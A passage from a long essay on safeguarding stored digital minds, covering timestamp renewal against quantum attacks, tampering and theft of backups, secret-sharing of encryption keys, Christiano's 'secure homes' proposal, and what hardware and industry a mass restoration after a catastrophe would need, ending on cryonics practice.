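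Signatures face a more sudden threat, because a large enough quantum computer could factor the long numbers behind RSA and break the elliptic-curve signatures that many systems use instead. No such machine exists yet. NIST published replacement standards in August 2024 and its final timetable, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), on 27 October 2026. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST will deprecate the vulnerable methods after 2030 (people may still use them at their own risk) and disallow them after 2035. According to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, the 2030 date covers RSA and elliptic-curve keys of every approved size. The most sensitive US federal systems must switch to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031.

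*Post-Quantum Has a Deadline* (Live Trading News, 2026) argues that signatures are less urgent than encryption, because a forger needs a quantum computer on the day of the forgery, whereas a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them later. This is right for a bank checking a login, but an archive relies on old signatures. A forger in 2045 could put a valid-looking signature dated 2030 on an altered Ada, so the custodian has to prove that the signature existed before anyone could have forged it.

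### Renewing the proof

Gondrom and colleagues solve this by adding a new time-stamp before the old one becomes unsafe. If only the signature method is weakening, the new stamp needs to cover only the old stamp. If the hash function is weakening, the custodian must reread the image, hash it together with all earlier stamps using a new function, and stamp the result. In the example below, the dates after 2035 are invented.

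| Year | What the custodian does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Stamps Ada's hash, using SHA-256 and RSA | First record |
| 2034 | Stamps the 2030 stamp with a quantum-resistant signature | RSA is about to become unsafe |
| 2070 | Hashes the image and both stamps with a new function, then stamps the result | SHA-256 is weakening |
| 2095 | Stamps the 2070 stamp with a newer signature | The 2070 signature is weakening |

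In 2100, a new custodian checks that the file matches the first timestamp, that each timestamp was still valid when the next one covered it, and that the last one is still valid.

Suppose instead that the custodian skipped the 2034 renewal, that someone could forge RSA signatures from 2040, and that the next stamp came in 2045. For those five years, anyone able to forge the signatures could have made an altered Ada with a valid-looking stamp from 2030. The 2045 stamp would cover a forgery just as well as the original, so it and later stamps can show only that the file has not changed since 2045. If the custodian printed the hash in a newspaper in 2030, a surviving copy of that newspaper could still date the image, because it does not depend on any signature.

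Renewing signatures takes little work, and one new timestamp can cover a whole population. Changing the hash function means reading a petabyte for each person, which takes one tape drive about a month. The custodian has to read only one of several identical copies, so the distant vaults can stay closed, but must retrieve any older generation of backups that exists only in a vault.

The custodian may also learn too late that a method has failed, since an intelligence agency that could forge signatures would probably keep quiet about it. New methods can fail too. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate for quantum-resistant encryption, in 62 minutes, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* Gondrom and colleagues therefore recommend keeping at least two records with different hash functions, signature methods and time-stamping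 services. If Ada's proof needs 25 renewals over 500 years and each has a 99% chance of coming in time, one chain has a 78% chance of remaining unbroken. With two independent chains, the chance that at least one remains unbroken is 95%. A war that stopped all renewals for a century would break both. Survivors would then have to compare copies from vaults under different management, or look for the hash in old newspapers.

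If the timestamp covers only the encrypted file, the custodian cannot replace a weak cipher without losing the link to the original proof. Gondrom and colleagues also warn that someone might choose a different key that decrypts the same file into different data. Timestamping a hash of the unencrypted image as well avoids both problems, and the hash reveals practically nothing about the person.

### A valid signature on an altered person

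Suppose that Ada sits on her city's council. On Saturday night an attacker edits her running mind so that she will side with him in every dispute with the council, and changes nothing else. On Sunday the custodian backs her up as usual. The backup's hash, signature and time-stamps are all valid because they were created after the edit. If the custodian carefully renews this evidence, it could still prove in 500 years that the stored mind has not changed since that Sunday, but it would not reveal the attacker's edit.

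The custodian might catch the edit by running Ada on a second machine that receives the same inputs and random numbers but calculates each new state independently. If both machines published a hash of her state every second, the hashes would differ from the moment of the edit. A live mirror would copy the edit, so its hashes would still match. The second machine might double Ada's experience and her running costs, and it would miss an attacker who changed her mind with forged letters and staged conversations, since both machines would respond to them identically.

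Restoring an authentic image also puts it at risk. Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how a computer can add something to a program that its programmers never wrote. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for the machine. Thompson described one that makes the login program accept a secret password whenever it translates that program. It also recognizes its own code, and adds both tricks whenever it translates that code into a new compiler. The programmer can then delete the tricks from the written code, and anyone who inspects it will find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015). He added that tampering gets harder to detect at lower levels, such as the instructions built into a chip.

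A machine that restores Ada could likewise check her hash, correctly report a match, and then change one loyalty while loading her into memory. In his 2009 doctoral dissertation, David A. Wheeler countered Thompson's attack by rebuilding the suspect compiler from its source code with the help of an unrelated compiler and comparing the results bit by bit. Custodians could similarly load Ada on two machines whose chips and software came from unrelated makers, and compare the resulting states before starting her. An attacker would then have to corrupt both machines in the same way to escape detection. Nguyen and Kay's one-page virtual machine would also help, since a small team could build its own version for the comparison.

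### Looking for a changed loyalty

To detect an edit made before the backup, people would have to examine the mind itself. The custodian could compare Ada's Sunday backup with an older one, which does not depend on anyone's memory or honesty and can narrow down when a change occurred. But living brains change all the time. If 10 terabytes of Ada's image change in a day, an edit to a million synapses would make up less than a millionth of the difference, and nobody can yet tell from synapses what a person is loyal to. The comparison would work much better for an artificial mind whose weights normally stay fixed, because any altered weight would stand out, and people could read through its notes. For either kind of mind, the comparison fails if the attack came before the oldest surviving backup.

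Ada's friends and colleagues might notice something that engineers would not think to look for, such as a sudden coolness toward an old ally, and an attacker would struggle to deceive all of them. But an implanted loyalty that affects only a few of Ada's votes might not show in daily life, and friends who dislike a sincere change of mind might mistake it for tampering. After a mass restoration, the friends and colleagues would also come from backups. If the same custodian stored everyone, an attacker who altered Ada's backup could have altered theirs too.

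Questioning the restored Ada could reveal missing memories, but it is a poor way to detect a changed loyalty. She remembers everything she should and sincerely believes that the loyalty is her own, so she would pass any lie detector. A real change of allegiance usually has a history that investigators could ask about, but people readily explain choices they never made. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

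Ada could make the questioning more useful by recording every year whom she trusts and why, and having the custodian time-stamp each statement. An unexplained reversal would then be grounds for suspicion of tampering, though not proof. An attacker who knew about the statements could make the edit look like a gradual change.

An attack on many people would be easier to detect than an attack on a few. If about 10,000 people in a city of a million change their allegiance in an ordinary month, and 50,000 do so between two backups made a month apart, something has probably happened to them, even if nobody can tell which individuals changed on their own. An attacker who needs to alter only a few council members would leave no such pattern.

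If the council suspected Ada, it could ask the custodian to restore her from a backup made before the suspicious change. She would lose the time since that backup, and if she had changed her mind for her own reasons, the restoration would also remove a loyalty that was really hers.

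## Theft of stored minds

A thief who copies Ada's backup changes none of its bits, so the hash and signatures still match and she may never learn of the theft. Extra copies protect her from fires, but they also give thieves more places to try, and a thief needs only one copy.

Suppose that five sites each hold a full copy of Ada. In any year, each site has an independent 1% chance of losing its copy and a 0.1% chance that a thief copies it. The custodian replaces lost copies every year. The chance of losing all five in one year is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. The chance of at least one theft in a century is

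1 − (1 − 0.001)^(5 × 100) ≈ 39%.

Keeping a single copy and never replacing it lowers the chance of theft to about 10% but raises the chance of losing the copy within the century to 63%. The cumulative risk of theft grows for as long as copies exist because nobody can undo a theft, whereas a custodian can replace a lost copy.

### What a thief can do with a mind

Someone who steals a stored copy of Ada can run it and ask her about things she never wrote down. The thief could wake her in a simulated office and have a fake colleague ask for a password. If she grew suspicious, the thief could delete the running copy and start again from the same file with a better story. If one story in a thousand would fool her, 5,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success, and she would remember none of the failures. The thief could also edit her, run a thousand copies of her at once, or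 sell copies. After the theft, Ada can change her passwords but can't get the copies back.

In *The Age of Em*, an economist's forecast of a society of brain emulations, Hanson (2016) predicts that most emulations would fear mind theft because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. For example, an employer might spend years training one worker in order to copy her, and a rival who stole a copy would get the training for free. Hanson also expects competition among copies to push wages down close to the cost of running them, which would remove most of the profit from slavery. That would make theft for labour less likely but would not deter a thief who wanted secrets or revenge.

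Frequent backups make a theft worse. Hanson estimates that emulated people could afford an archive copy for every five minutes of their experience. Ada would accumulate over 100,000 copies a year, and a thief who took the whole archive could choose one made when she was unusually frightened or trusting.

AI companies already face a similar problem with the weights of their models. Whoever obtains the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards or train it for other purposes. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week they were on a public file-sharing network and could not be recalled. 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* includes the question of whether anyone can protect weights from sophisticated attackers. Dormant backups in a vault are easier to protect because they can stay encrypted until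 somebody needs them, whereas an AI company has to load its weights onto many machines to serve customers.

### Encryption and the lost key

A modern cipher scrambles a file with a 256-bit key, which has far too many possible values for a thief to try them all. Encryption takes little computing power. A processor that encrypts five gigabytes a second would finish Ada's petabyte in a little over two days.

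If a backup is encrypted, losing the key is as fatal as losing the file. The programmer Stefan Thomas forgot the password to a drive that held the keys to 7,002 bitcoins, and by 2021 he had used eight of the ten guesses the device allowed. If the drive had held the only backup of a dead person, forgetting the password would have made the death permanent. Memorizing the key would not help Ada, because other people will need it after she dies, and her backup's memory of it is inside the encrypted file.

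While Ada is running, her custodian can respond to a lost key by making a new backup with a new key. The custodian cannot do this after a catastrophe has destroyed her running copy.

Encryption by itself leaves the custodian with the same trade-off. If one site keeps the only key, Ada again has a 1% chance of loss each year. If all five sites keep the key beside the encrypted file, a thief again needs to break into only one of them. But the custodian now has to protect 32 bytes instead of a petabyte, and a secret that small is easy to split.

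### Splitting the key

A threshold scheme splits a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover it and fewer reveal nothing. Adi Shamir published the best-known one in 1979. For a scheme in which any three of five shares suffice, the custodian hides the secret in a parabola,

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*²,

where *s* is the secret and *a* and *b* are random. The shares are *f*(1) to *f*(5). All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number.

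With the prime 13, the secret 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the five shares are 2, 7, 9, 8 and 4. The first three recover the secret through the formula 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3), which gives 6 − 21 + 9 = −6, or 7 modulo 13. A thief with only the first two shares knows that the secret is *f*(3) − 15 modulo 13. But *f*(3) could be any of 13 numbers, so the secret could be too, and no amount of computing would narrow it down. A real scheme uses a prime large enough for a 256-bit key.

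Suppose each site holds one share of Ada's key and a copy of her encrypted file, the risks are the same as before, and the custodian renews the shares every year. Within a single year, three or more sites would have to lose their shares for the key to be lost, and a thief would have to rob three sites to run her.

| Shares needed, out of five | Yearly chance of losing the key | Yearly chance of theft |
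|---|---|---|
| 1 (every site has the whole key) | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 200 |
| 2 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 20 | 1 in a million billion |

The best row depends on how bad Ada considers theft compared with permanent loss. If she thinks they are equally bad, requiring two shares is about as good as requiring three. If she thinks theft is worse, requiring three is best until she considers theft about 100,000 times as bad as loss.

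The scheme also protects Ada from her custodians. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, uses Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, on which one person is vulnerable to another who alone can supply something she needs to flourish and is free to withhold it, and adds that she becomes less vulnerable as the number of independent suppliers grows. If five custodians each held a full copy, Ada would not depend on any one of them, but each could secretly run her. If opening her file takes three of five shares, it would take at least three custodians to run her in secret or to keep her dormant by withholding their shares.

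### Renewing the shares

Without renewal, a thief could collect one share this year and two others decades later. The chance that three of the five sites are robbed within a century is about 0.7%. With yearly renewal, the thief would have to rob three sites in the same year, and the chance of that happening within a century is about one in a million.

Amir Herzberg and colleagues showed in 1995 how sites can renew their shares without reconstructing the secret. Each site picks a random parabola that equals zero at *x* = 0 and gives every site, including itself, the parabola's value at that site's *x*. Each site then adds the values it receives to its old share. Because all the new parabolas are zero at *x* = 0, the secret stays the same. In the example, if the added parabolas sum to 4*x* + 6*x*², the first three shares change from 2, 7 and 9 to 12, 0 and 10, which still give 7. Combining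 the old first share with the new second and third gives 3 instead. The sites have to destroy their old shares, including any forgotten copies, or a thief can collect three from the same past year and recover the secret.

Renewal does not protect a file that a thief already has. If a thief stole Ada's file in 2030 and someone found a flaw in its cipher in 2130, the thief's heirs could open the file and wake Ada as she was in 2030, even if the custodian had since encrypted her again with a new key. Renewal can protect an old proof, however, because the custodian can add a new signature before the old one fails. Quantum computers probably threaten the cipher less than they threaten RSA, so the custodian should not rely on RSA when sending Ada's key over a network.

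Splitting the image itself would remove this danger, because a thief could learn nothing from two shares, however powerful computers became. Each share of a one-petabyte image is also a petabyte, so five shares take up no more space than five full copies. But for each renewal, every site has to send a petabyte of random numbers to each of the other four. Over the one-gigabit connection in the earlier example, that takes 400 days, so a yearly renewal would not finish before the next one was due. In practice, custodians would split only the key and keep full copies of the encrypted file.

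### Secure and insecure computing

All these figures assume that break-ins are rare. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger of brain emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power from thieves, but more likely to destabilize international politics if thieves can easily take it.

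Stolen computers become much more valuable when people can run on them. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley explained that an emulation with a thousand times the resources could have a thousand times the capacity by copying itself. Poor security would let a thief steal both the minds and the machines to run them on. Eckersley also worried that rival groups of emulations might have reason to attack first, and that such attacks could escalate.

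The same uncertainty affects whether researchers should publish their software. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour openness, which they think makes emulation safer if the computers can be kept secure but may make it more dangerous if they cannot. A vault poses a similar problem, because survivors need the simulator stored beside Ada's image to restore her, and a thief would find it just as useful.

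A threshold scheme greatly reduces the risk of theft when each site is well protected, but it helps much less when the sites are poorly protected. If the yearly chance of theft at each site were 1%, thieves would almost certainly get at least one of five full copies within a century, but their chance over that century of getting three of five shares in the same year would be only 0.1%. If the yearly chance at each site were 10%, their chance of getting three shares would rise to 58%. The sites may also share a weakness. If the yearly chance of theft at each site were 0.1% and thefts were independent, the chance of losing three shares in the same year would be about one in a million over a century. A 0.01% yearly chance that one attack opens all five sites would raise that to about 1%. Eckersley said of shutdown codes for military drones that a system could require several keys out of a larger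 set, but that thieves could steal the keys.

### Christiano's secure home

The custodian has to rebuild the key to restore Ada, and the machine that runs her can then read everything. *Secure homes for digital people* (Christiano 2021) proposes a way to protect digital people even from the owner of the machine that runs them. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that if two programs have the same length and do the same thing, nobody can tell which one a rewritten version came from. Christiano would apply it to a program containing a person and a simulated home that the person controls.

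The state of Ada and her home would be encrypted whenever it was outside this program. At each step, the program would check the signature on the state, decrypt the state, advance Ada by a moment, and then encrypt and sign the result. The machine's owner could run or stop her but not read or edit her. Inside the home, she would decide what to see and hear, and could pause herself for as long as she liked.

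Christiano estimates that obfuscation would slow Ada down by a factor of something like ten billion, so one second of her life would take over 300 years to run. The slowdown might shrink greatly if engineers obfuscated only a small controller and did most of the computation on encrypted data. Christiano would not be surprised if the factor eventually fell to two, but also finds 10,000 plausible, and expects the protection to remain too expensive for most digital people. Attackers could still look for bugs in the home by sending it trillions of malicious inputs, or persuade Ada to reveal her own code.

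Thieves could also save Ada's encrypted state and replay it, so the trick with the false colleague would still work if she agreed to talk. To prevent this, *Secure homes for digital people* proposes adding a small tamper-resistant chip that numbers and signs each input. Ada's program accepts an input only if it has the right number. If a thief rewinds her from step 900 to step 500, her program will accept a new input only if it is signed with an old number, and the chip will not sign one. The blog post *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* notes that attackers have broken many kinds of secure hardware.

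Christiano also describes a version with simpler devices, each of which holds two secrets and reveals only one. The program turns each input into a 100-bit hash, and each bit determines which secret one of 100 devices must reveal. A second input at the same step would normally produce a different hash and require a secret that some device can no longer reveal. An attacker could get around this by finding two inputs with the same hash, which takes about 2⁵⁰ attempts. That is feasible for anyone who can compute the hashes outside the program. Using 256 devices per step would fix this.

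### When protection blocks restoration

One reader of Christiano's post objected that the chip would make backups nearly useless. Restoring Ada from Sunday's backup is also a rewind, so her program would reject any new input. The custodian could bring her up to date only by replaying every signed input since Sunday in the original order, and a captor would probably not hand over the record of those inputs.

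A custodian who kept that record could replay it exactly to restore the memories Ada had formed since the backup, which an ordinary restoration would lose. If her senses took in ten megabits a second, a day's inputs would fill about 108 gigabytes, roughly a hundredth of the space that her daily changes take up. But the replay would take as long as the original days unless she ran faster, and if the chip burned in the same fire as Ada, nothing could sign her next input.

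The reader proposed letting trusted parties certify that the running copy is gone and allow a restart from an older state. The five custodians could do this, with any three authorizing a new chip, but three dishonest custodians could start a second Ada while the first was still alive. The reader also wanted a limit on how far back a restart could go and some protection against a host who deletes Ada or pauses her forever.

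Any unprotected copy made before Ada moved into her secure home would remain a risk, because a thief could run it without the chip. The custodian would have to destroy those copies, even though they might be the only ones made before an undetected edit to her mind.

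## What must survive for restoration to be possible

Ada's backup does nothing until somebody loads it into a working machine, however well a custodian has stored and guarded it. After a fire, the custodian can rent a machine in another city, but after a worldwide catastrophe there may be none to rent and nobody alive who could build one.

### What depends on what

| To start Ada, there must be | That depends on |
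|---|---|
| Someone or something to begin | Survivors, or a machine that is still running |
| Electricity | A generator, fuel or flowing water, and a control system |
| Cooling | Electricity for fans and pumps |
| Processors and memory | Electricity, cooling and, as parts wear out, a chip factory |
| A reader for the tape or glass | Electricity and a computer to receive the data |
| The simulator | A processor that can run it |
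| The keys | Enough custodians with shares, and a way to reach them |

Each row depends mostly on the rows above it, but some dependencies are circular. Computers control the power grid and also need power from it. Chip factories are full of machines that contain chips. The engineers who could rebuild a chip factory may exist only as backups that need chips to run.

Keys can also depend on one another in a circle. Suppose Ada's five custodians are digital people who died in the same disaster. If they held the shares of one another's keys, nobody can open their backups or Ada's. The custodians can avoid this by giving some shares to biological people or sealing them in hardware at several sites.

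### How a dead grid restarts

Grid operators already plan for one such circular dependency. A large power station needs electricity for its pumps, fans and controls before it can produce any, so after a total grid failure most stations cannot start on their own. Operators therefore keep a few that can, and starting one this way is called a black start. In a hydroelectric station, for example, a battery or a small diesel generator can open the gates and energize the generator, and falling water then drives the turbine.

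The first station sends power down one line to a larger station, which then starts. The operators reconnect customers in blocks, because supply and demand have to match at every moment. If they add too many at once, the generators slow down and disconnect, and the operators have to start over. Several regions can restart separately and join up once their currents alternate in step.

On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power within seconds. Operators restarted hydroelectric stations and drew power from France and Morocco, and Spain's main grid was working again in about 16 hours. The operators had undamaged power stations, trained staff and neighbours with electricity, all of which survivors of a worldwide catastrophe might lack.

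Restoration could begin in the same way, with a small system that needs nothing from outside. A generator with hand-operated controls could power a computer that runs a few digital engineers, who could then repair a larger power supply to support more engineers. As on the grid, starting minds faster than the power supply grew could bring down the whole system.

### Material closure

A black start works because the rest of the grid is still there. If factories are gone too, survivors need to know how much industry they must keep to rebuild the rest. NASA studied a similar problem in a 1980 summer project, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. One chapter, *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), describes a 100-ton "seed" that lands on the Moon, takes a year to unpack itself, and then makes 100 tons of machinery a year from lunar soil, including copies of itself.

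Such a factory has closure if it can supply everything it needs to build another. The NASA team distinguished closure of matter, energy and information. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had estimated that 90 to 96% closure of matter was attainable. The team called the remaining items "vitamin parts" because a factory needs them in small amounts but cannot make them. The team's examples include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

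Filling a gap often creates new ones, because the machine that makes the missing part has parts of its own. If each part requires on average *r* new kinds of part, a list of *n* parts grows to

*n*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *n*/(1 − *r*),

as long as *r* is less than 1. If *r* is 0.5, the list doubles, and if *r* is 0.99, it becomes a hundred times as long. If *r* is 1 or more, it never ends. The team cites an argument by two NASA engineers, von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, that closure must be possible because all existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part. That is true, but the finite list could be as long as the whole world economy's. The team itself wrote that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

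The last few per cent of closure also require the most soil. A factory that used only 18 common elements would have to process 45 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of product to reach full closure, and one that used the 84 elements of American industry would have to process almost 3,000 kilograms. Either could pass 90% closure with 14 kilograms or less.

A stockpile of vitamin parts can postpone the problem, but a growing factory uses it up quickly. Suppose a 100-ton factory makes 95% of its own mass and doubles every year. It needs 5 tons of vitamin parts in the first year, 10 in the second and 20 in the third. A stockpile of 155 tons lasts five years, and doubling the stockpile adds only about one more year.

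### Chips

Chips were a light import from Earth for the lunar factory, but they are the main product in a mass restoration. A society that could make 95% of a data centre by weight, but no chips, would soon have to stop restoring people.

Chips are also among the hardest things to make. The US Semiconductor Industry Association reported that in 2022 Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, those below 10 nanometres, and South Korea had the rest. The Taiwanese company TSMC has since begun production in Arizona, which spreads the risk a little. The newest chips also require a lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes. It contains about 100,000 parts, and its mirrors come from one German company, Zeiss. Most of the very pure quartz used in crucibles for melting silicon comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, where a hurricane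 stopped mining in September 2024.

One regional war could therefore end the production of advanced chips everywhere, even if it left most of the world's people and data centres unharmed. Survivors could still use the chips they had, and might be able to make older kinds, which more countries produce. Nvidia's K40 processor, from 2013, does arithmetic at about a sixteenth of the speed of its H100, from 2022, and has about a seventh as much memory.

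### What one mind needs to run

Nobody knows how many chips a restored person would need. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because it is unclear how much biological detail an emulation must include. They cite the range in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations a second for a human brain. One H100 chip does about 10¹⁵, enough for the low end. The high end would take ten billion copies of Colossus, the cluster of 100,000 H100s that xAI built in 2024.

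Zanichelli and colleagues also made estimates for two specific models. In the simpler one, each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. In the more detailed one, each neuron has five compartments with their own ion channels, and synapses briefly weaken or strengthen. They estimate that running the detailed model for a human brain would take a cluster close in capability to Colossus. Even that model leaves out the long-term changes in synapses that store memories, so Ada could not form new memories if she ran on it.

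These figures could also fall. Most simulations update every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times a second. Software that updated a synapse only when a signal arrived would need far less computation, perhaps several orders of magnitude less, though the reduction would be smaller if many neurons fired at once.

Memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. The supercomputer El Capitan does 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough for 1,740 people at the low end of the range. But it has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, and if Ada's one-petabyte image had to stay there while she ran, the machine could hold only five people like her. On H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, she would fill 12,500 chips drawing almost 9 megawatts. At that rate, a billion people like her would use about 2,500 times as much electricity as the world now produces.

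Mass restoration therefore needs much better hardware than exists today. A billion people running at one kilowatt each would use one terawatt, a little under a third of the world's current electricity output. A kilowatt per person seems physically possible, since a living brain runs on about 20 watts. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the links between chips have been improving much more slowly than processors.

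### How long it would take to restore a billion people

Suppose that such hardware exists, that a catastrophe leaves a billion people stored, and that the surviving machines can run 10,000 of them. If capacity doubles every year, it reaches a billion after

log₂(1,000,000,000 / 10,000) = log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 years,

or about 17 years. Most of the restorations come at the end. After ten years only 1% of the people are running, and the average wait is about 15 years. The question of who goes first would therefore matter a great deal.

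| Minds that surviving machines can run | Capacity doubles every year | Every two years | Every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 years | 47 years | 116 years |
| 10,000 | 17 years | 33 years | 83 years |
| 1,000,000 | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |

A society whose industry doubles every year would recover seven years sooner if it had protected a hundred times as many machines. If its industry doubled every two years instead, recovery would take about 17 years longer. Planners should therefore care more about what lets industry grow than about how many computers they put in bunkers.

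Yearly doubling is possible in a healthy economy. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the computing power of all Nvidia chips in use grew about 2.3-fold a year between 2019 and 2024. But that growth relied on suppliers in many countries, and growth in a damaged economy would probably be much slower. NASA's team assumed that its seed could copy itself in a year. It also calculated that capacity would grow about 2.7-fold a year if all the machines worked together on each new copy, which would shorten the 17 years to less than 12.

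Errors in estimating how much computation one mind needs have a surprisingly small effect on the schedule. If each person needs a thousand times more computation than planners expected, the surviving machines can run a thousandth as many people, and restoration takes ten more doublings. Using chips a sixteenth as powerful adds four. But the estimates that Zanichelli and colleagues cite span 50 doublings, and no society could double its electricity supply that many times.

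Other parts of the process also have to keep up. In the last year of the example, the custodians would restore half a billion people. A tape drive takes 29 days to read one petabyte, so they would need about 40 million drives.

### Surviving people

Biological humans who survive can begin the restoration themselves if they still have electricity and computers. Rodriguez estimated in 2020 that human extinction would be very unlikely even if 90% of people died in a nuclear war with a severe winter. If 99.99% died, leaving 800,000, she thought extinction would still be fairly unlikely. She thought the chance of extinction would pass 50% somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

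Restoration requires much more than survival. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, argues that a greatly reduced population could not sustain much of modern industry and might have to repeat a substantial part of past technological development. In a later post, Rodriguez guesses that regaining present technology would take 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic case. She published the post as a rough, outdated draft and says she now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming harder for millennia.

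Restoration might avoid much of this delay if it began early. Rodriguez expects leftover food and goods to support survivors for one to ten years, which she calls the grace period. Computers would have a grace period too, perhaps a few decades long, before too many parts failed. If survivors restored some engineers in that time, the engineers could help keep power stations and factories running. Otherwise, survivors would probably have to rebuild industry without the backups, and by the time they had, only backups on glass or another durable medium would still be readable. Rodriguez also thinks recovery becomes much harder once everyone who ran the old systems has died. Stored engineers could prevent that loss of experience.

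People busy finding food may not give priority to computers. The first restored minds would have to be useful to them within weeks, for example by diagnosing illnesses or repairing water pumps.

### A crew that is already running

A second possibility is a small group of digital minds that keeps running at a protected site. It could survive a plague that killed every human, and it needs no minimum number to reproduce, whereas Rodriguez puts the minimum viable human population at 100 to 1,000. Forethought argues that a civilization of artificial minds could do every necessary task without humans. That assumes AI systems that match people at all tasks and machines that can do physical work. If no humans survived, a group without robots could not even replace a broken fan.

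The crew would also face dangers that a dormant backup avoids, because it needs power every day and a software attack could reach it through any connection. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, name isolation and self-sufficiency as qualities a successful refuge for humans needs, and a digital crew would need them for the same reasons. But an isolated crew might not learn for months that the outside world had collapsed.

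### An automatic start

An automatic system could wait for centuries without anyone awake. NASA's lunar seed would have been automatic, with robots laying out its site, putting up temporary solar panels and assembling the factory. The robots and their computer would have picked the exact building site, but maps made from orbit would already have largely determined the choice. After a catastrophe, an automatic system might have no up-to-date map and would have to cope with whatever damage it found.

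An automatic restoration system would also have to detect that a catastrophe had happened. If it checks once a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm over 500 years is about 17%. If it then restored everyone, it would create second copies of people who were still alive. Requiring several independent signs, such as silence from many radio stations and from the custodians, would make false alarms much rarer, but the system might then miss a real catastrophe that left a few transmitters on.

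Keys are a more serious problem. If the machine can open a billion backups without anyone's help, so can a thief who takes the machine or feeds it false signs of a catastrophe. The custodians would lose the protection they gained by splitting the keys.

The automatic system should probably wake only a small crew of volunteers, and the only keys kept at the site should be those to the crew's images. A false alarm would then wake a few dozen people who had agreed to it. After a real catastrophe, the crew could investigate, contact any survivors and collect the key shares for everyone else.

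### A minimal restart kit

The crew's hardware has to run on a generator that can start without outside power. Twenty emulated people like Ada would need about 175 megawatts on today's chips, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station. An artificial mind with a terabyte of weights fits on 13 H100s, which draw about 9 kilowatts, and the same chips can run several copies at once, each with its own notes. If 5% of the chips failed every year, 33 spares would last 50 years. If artificial minds became competent engineers, they would be the obvious first crew, even if the purpose were to restore emulated humans.

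| What the kit holds | Why |
|---|---|
| A small water turbine or solar panels, with manual controls | They start without a grid and do not need diesel, which spoils within a few years |
| Processors, memory and sealed spares | The crew can work for decades without a chip factory |
| Fans and simple air cooling | Water cooling has more parts that can fail |
| Two readers for each storage medium in use | Survivors may find no others |
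| The simulator, ready to run on those processors, and its full description | The crew can start at once and later move to new hardware |
| The crew's images and the keys to them | Nobody has to find a custodian first |
| Robots, hand tools and spare parts | The crew needs some way to repair things |
| Printed instructions with diagrams | Human survivors can read them without electricity |
| An encrypted list of other vaults and of who holds key shares | The crew can reach everyone else's backups, but a thief cannot read the list |

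Beckstead's doubts about refuges apply to such a kit. He argues that many catastrophes would do too little damage for a refuge to matter, and that others, such as a hostile AI, would destroy the refuge too. In catastrophes between these extremes, most of the surviving food and skills would be outside the refuge, so its main advantage would be that the people inside were isolated and well coordinated. A kit would likewise add little if thousands of engineers and data centres survived elsewhere. It would be far more useful after a pandemic that left the machines intact but killed almost everyone who understood them. The kit would then need few chips of its own, because the crew could collect them from abandoned data centres, but it would need robots that could travel.

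## Cryonics and brain preservation as existing practice

Nobody can make a mind image of a person today, but several hundred people have paid a custodian to keep their brains after death, hoping that someone will revive them or read out their minds. Cryonics providers store bodies, heads or brains in extreme cold, and a few newer organizations treat the brain with chemicals first. Each customer's preserved brain is a single copy that nobody can read yet, and nobody knows how long the custodian will have to keep it.

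Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife* counts about half a dozen providers. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan, founded in 1976, holds more than 250 people and charges $28,000 to $45,000. Alcor, in Arizona, took its 131st patient in December 2014.

### Turning a brain into glass

That patient was Stephen Coles, a professor who studied ageing. He had moved to a hospice near Alcor and died there at about ten in the morning. *A Controversial Cryonics Procedure Could Finally Make Immortality Possible* (2026) describes what followed. A team restarted his circulation with a machine that compresses the chest, injected drugs to stop his blood from clotting, cooled him in ice water and replaced his blood with an organ preservation solution. At Alcor, surgeons removed his head, pumped cryoprotectants (medical antifreeze) through it and took out the brain. By dinnertime the brain was at −140 °C.

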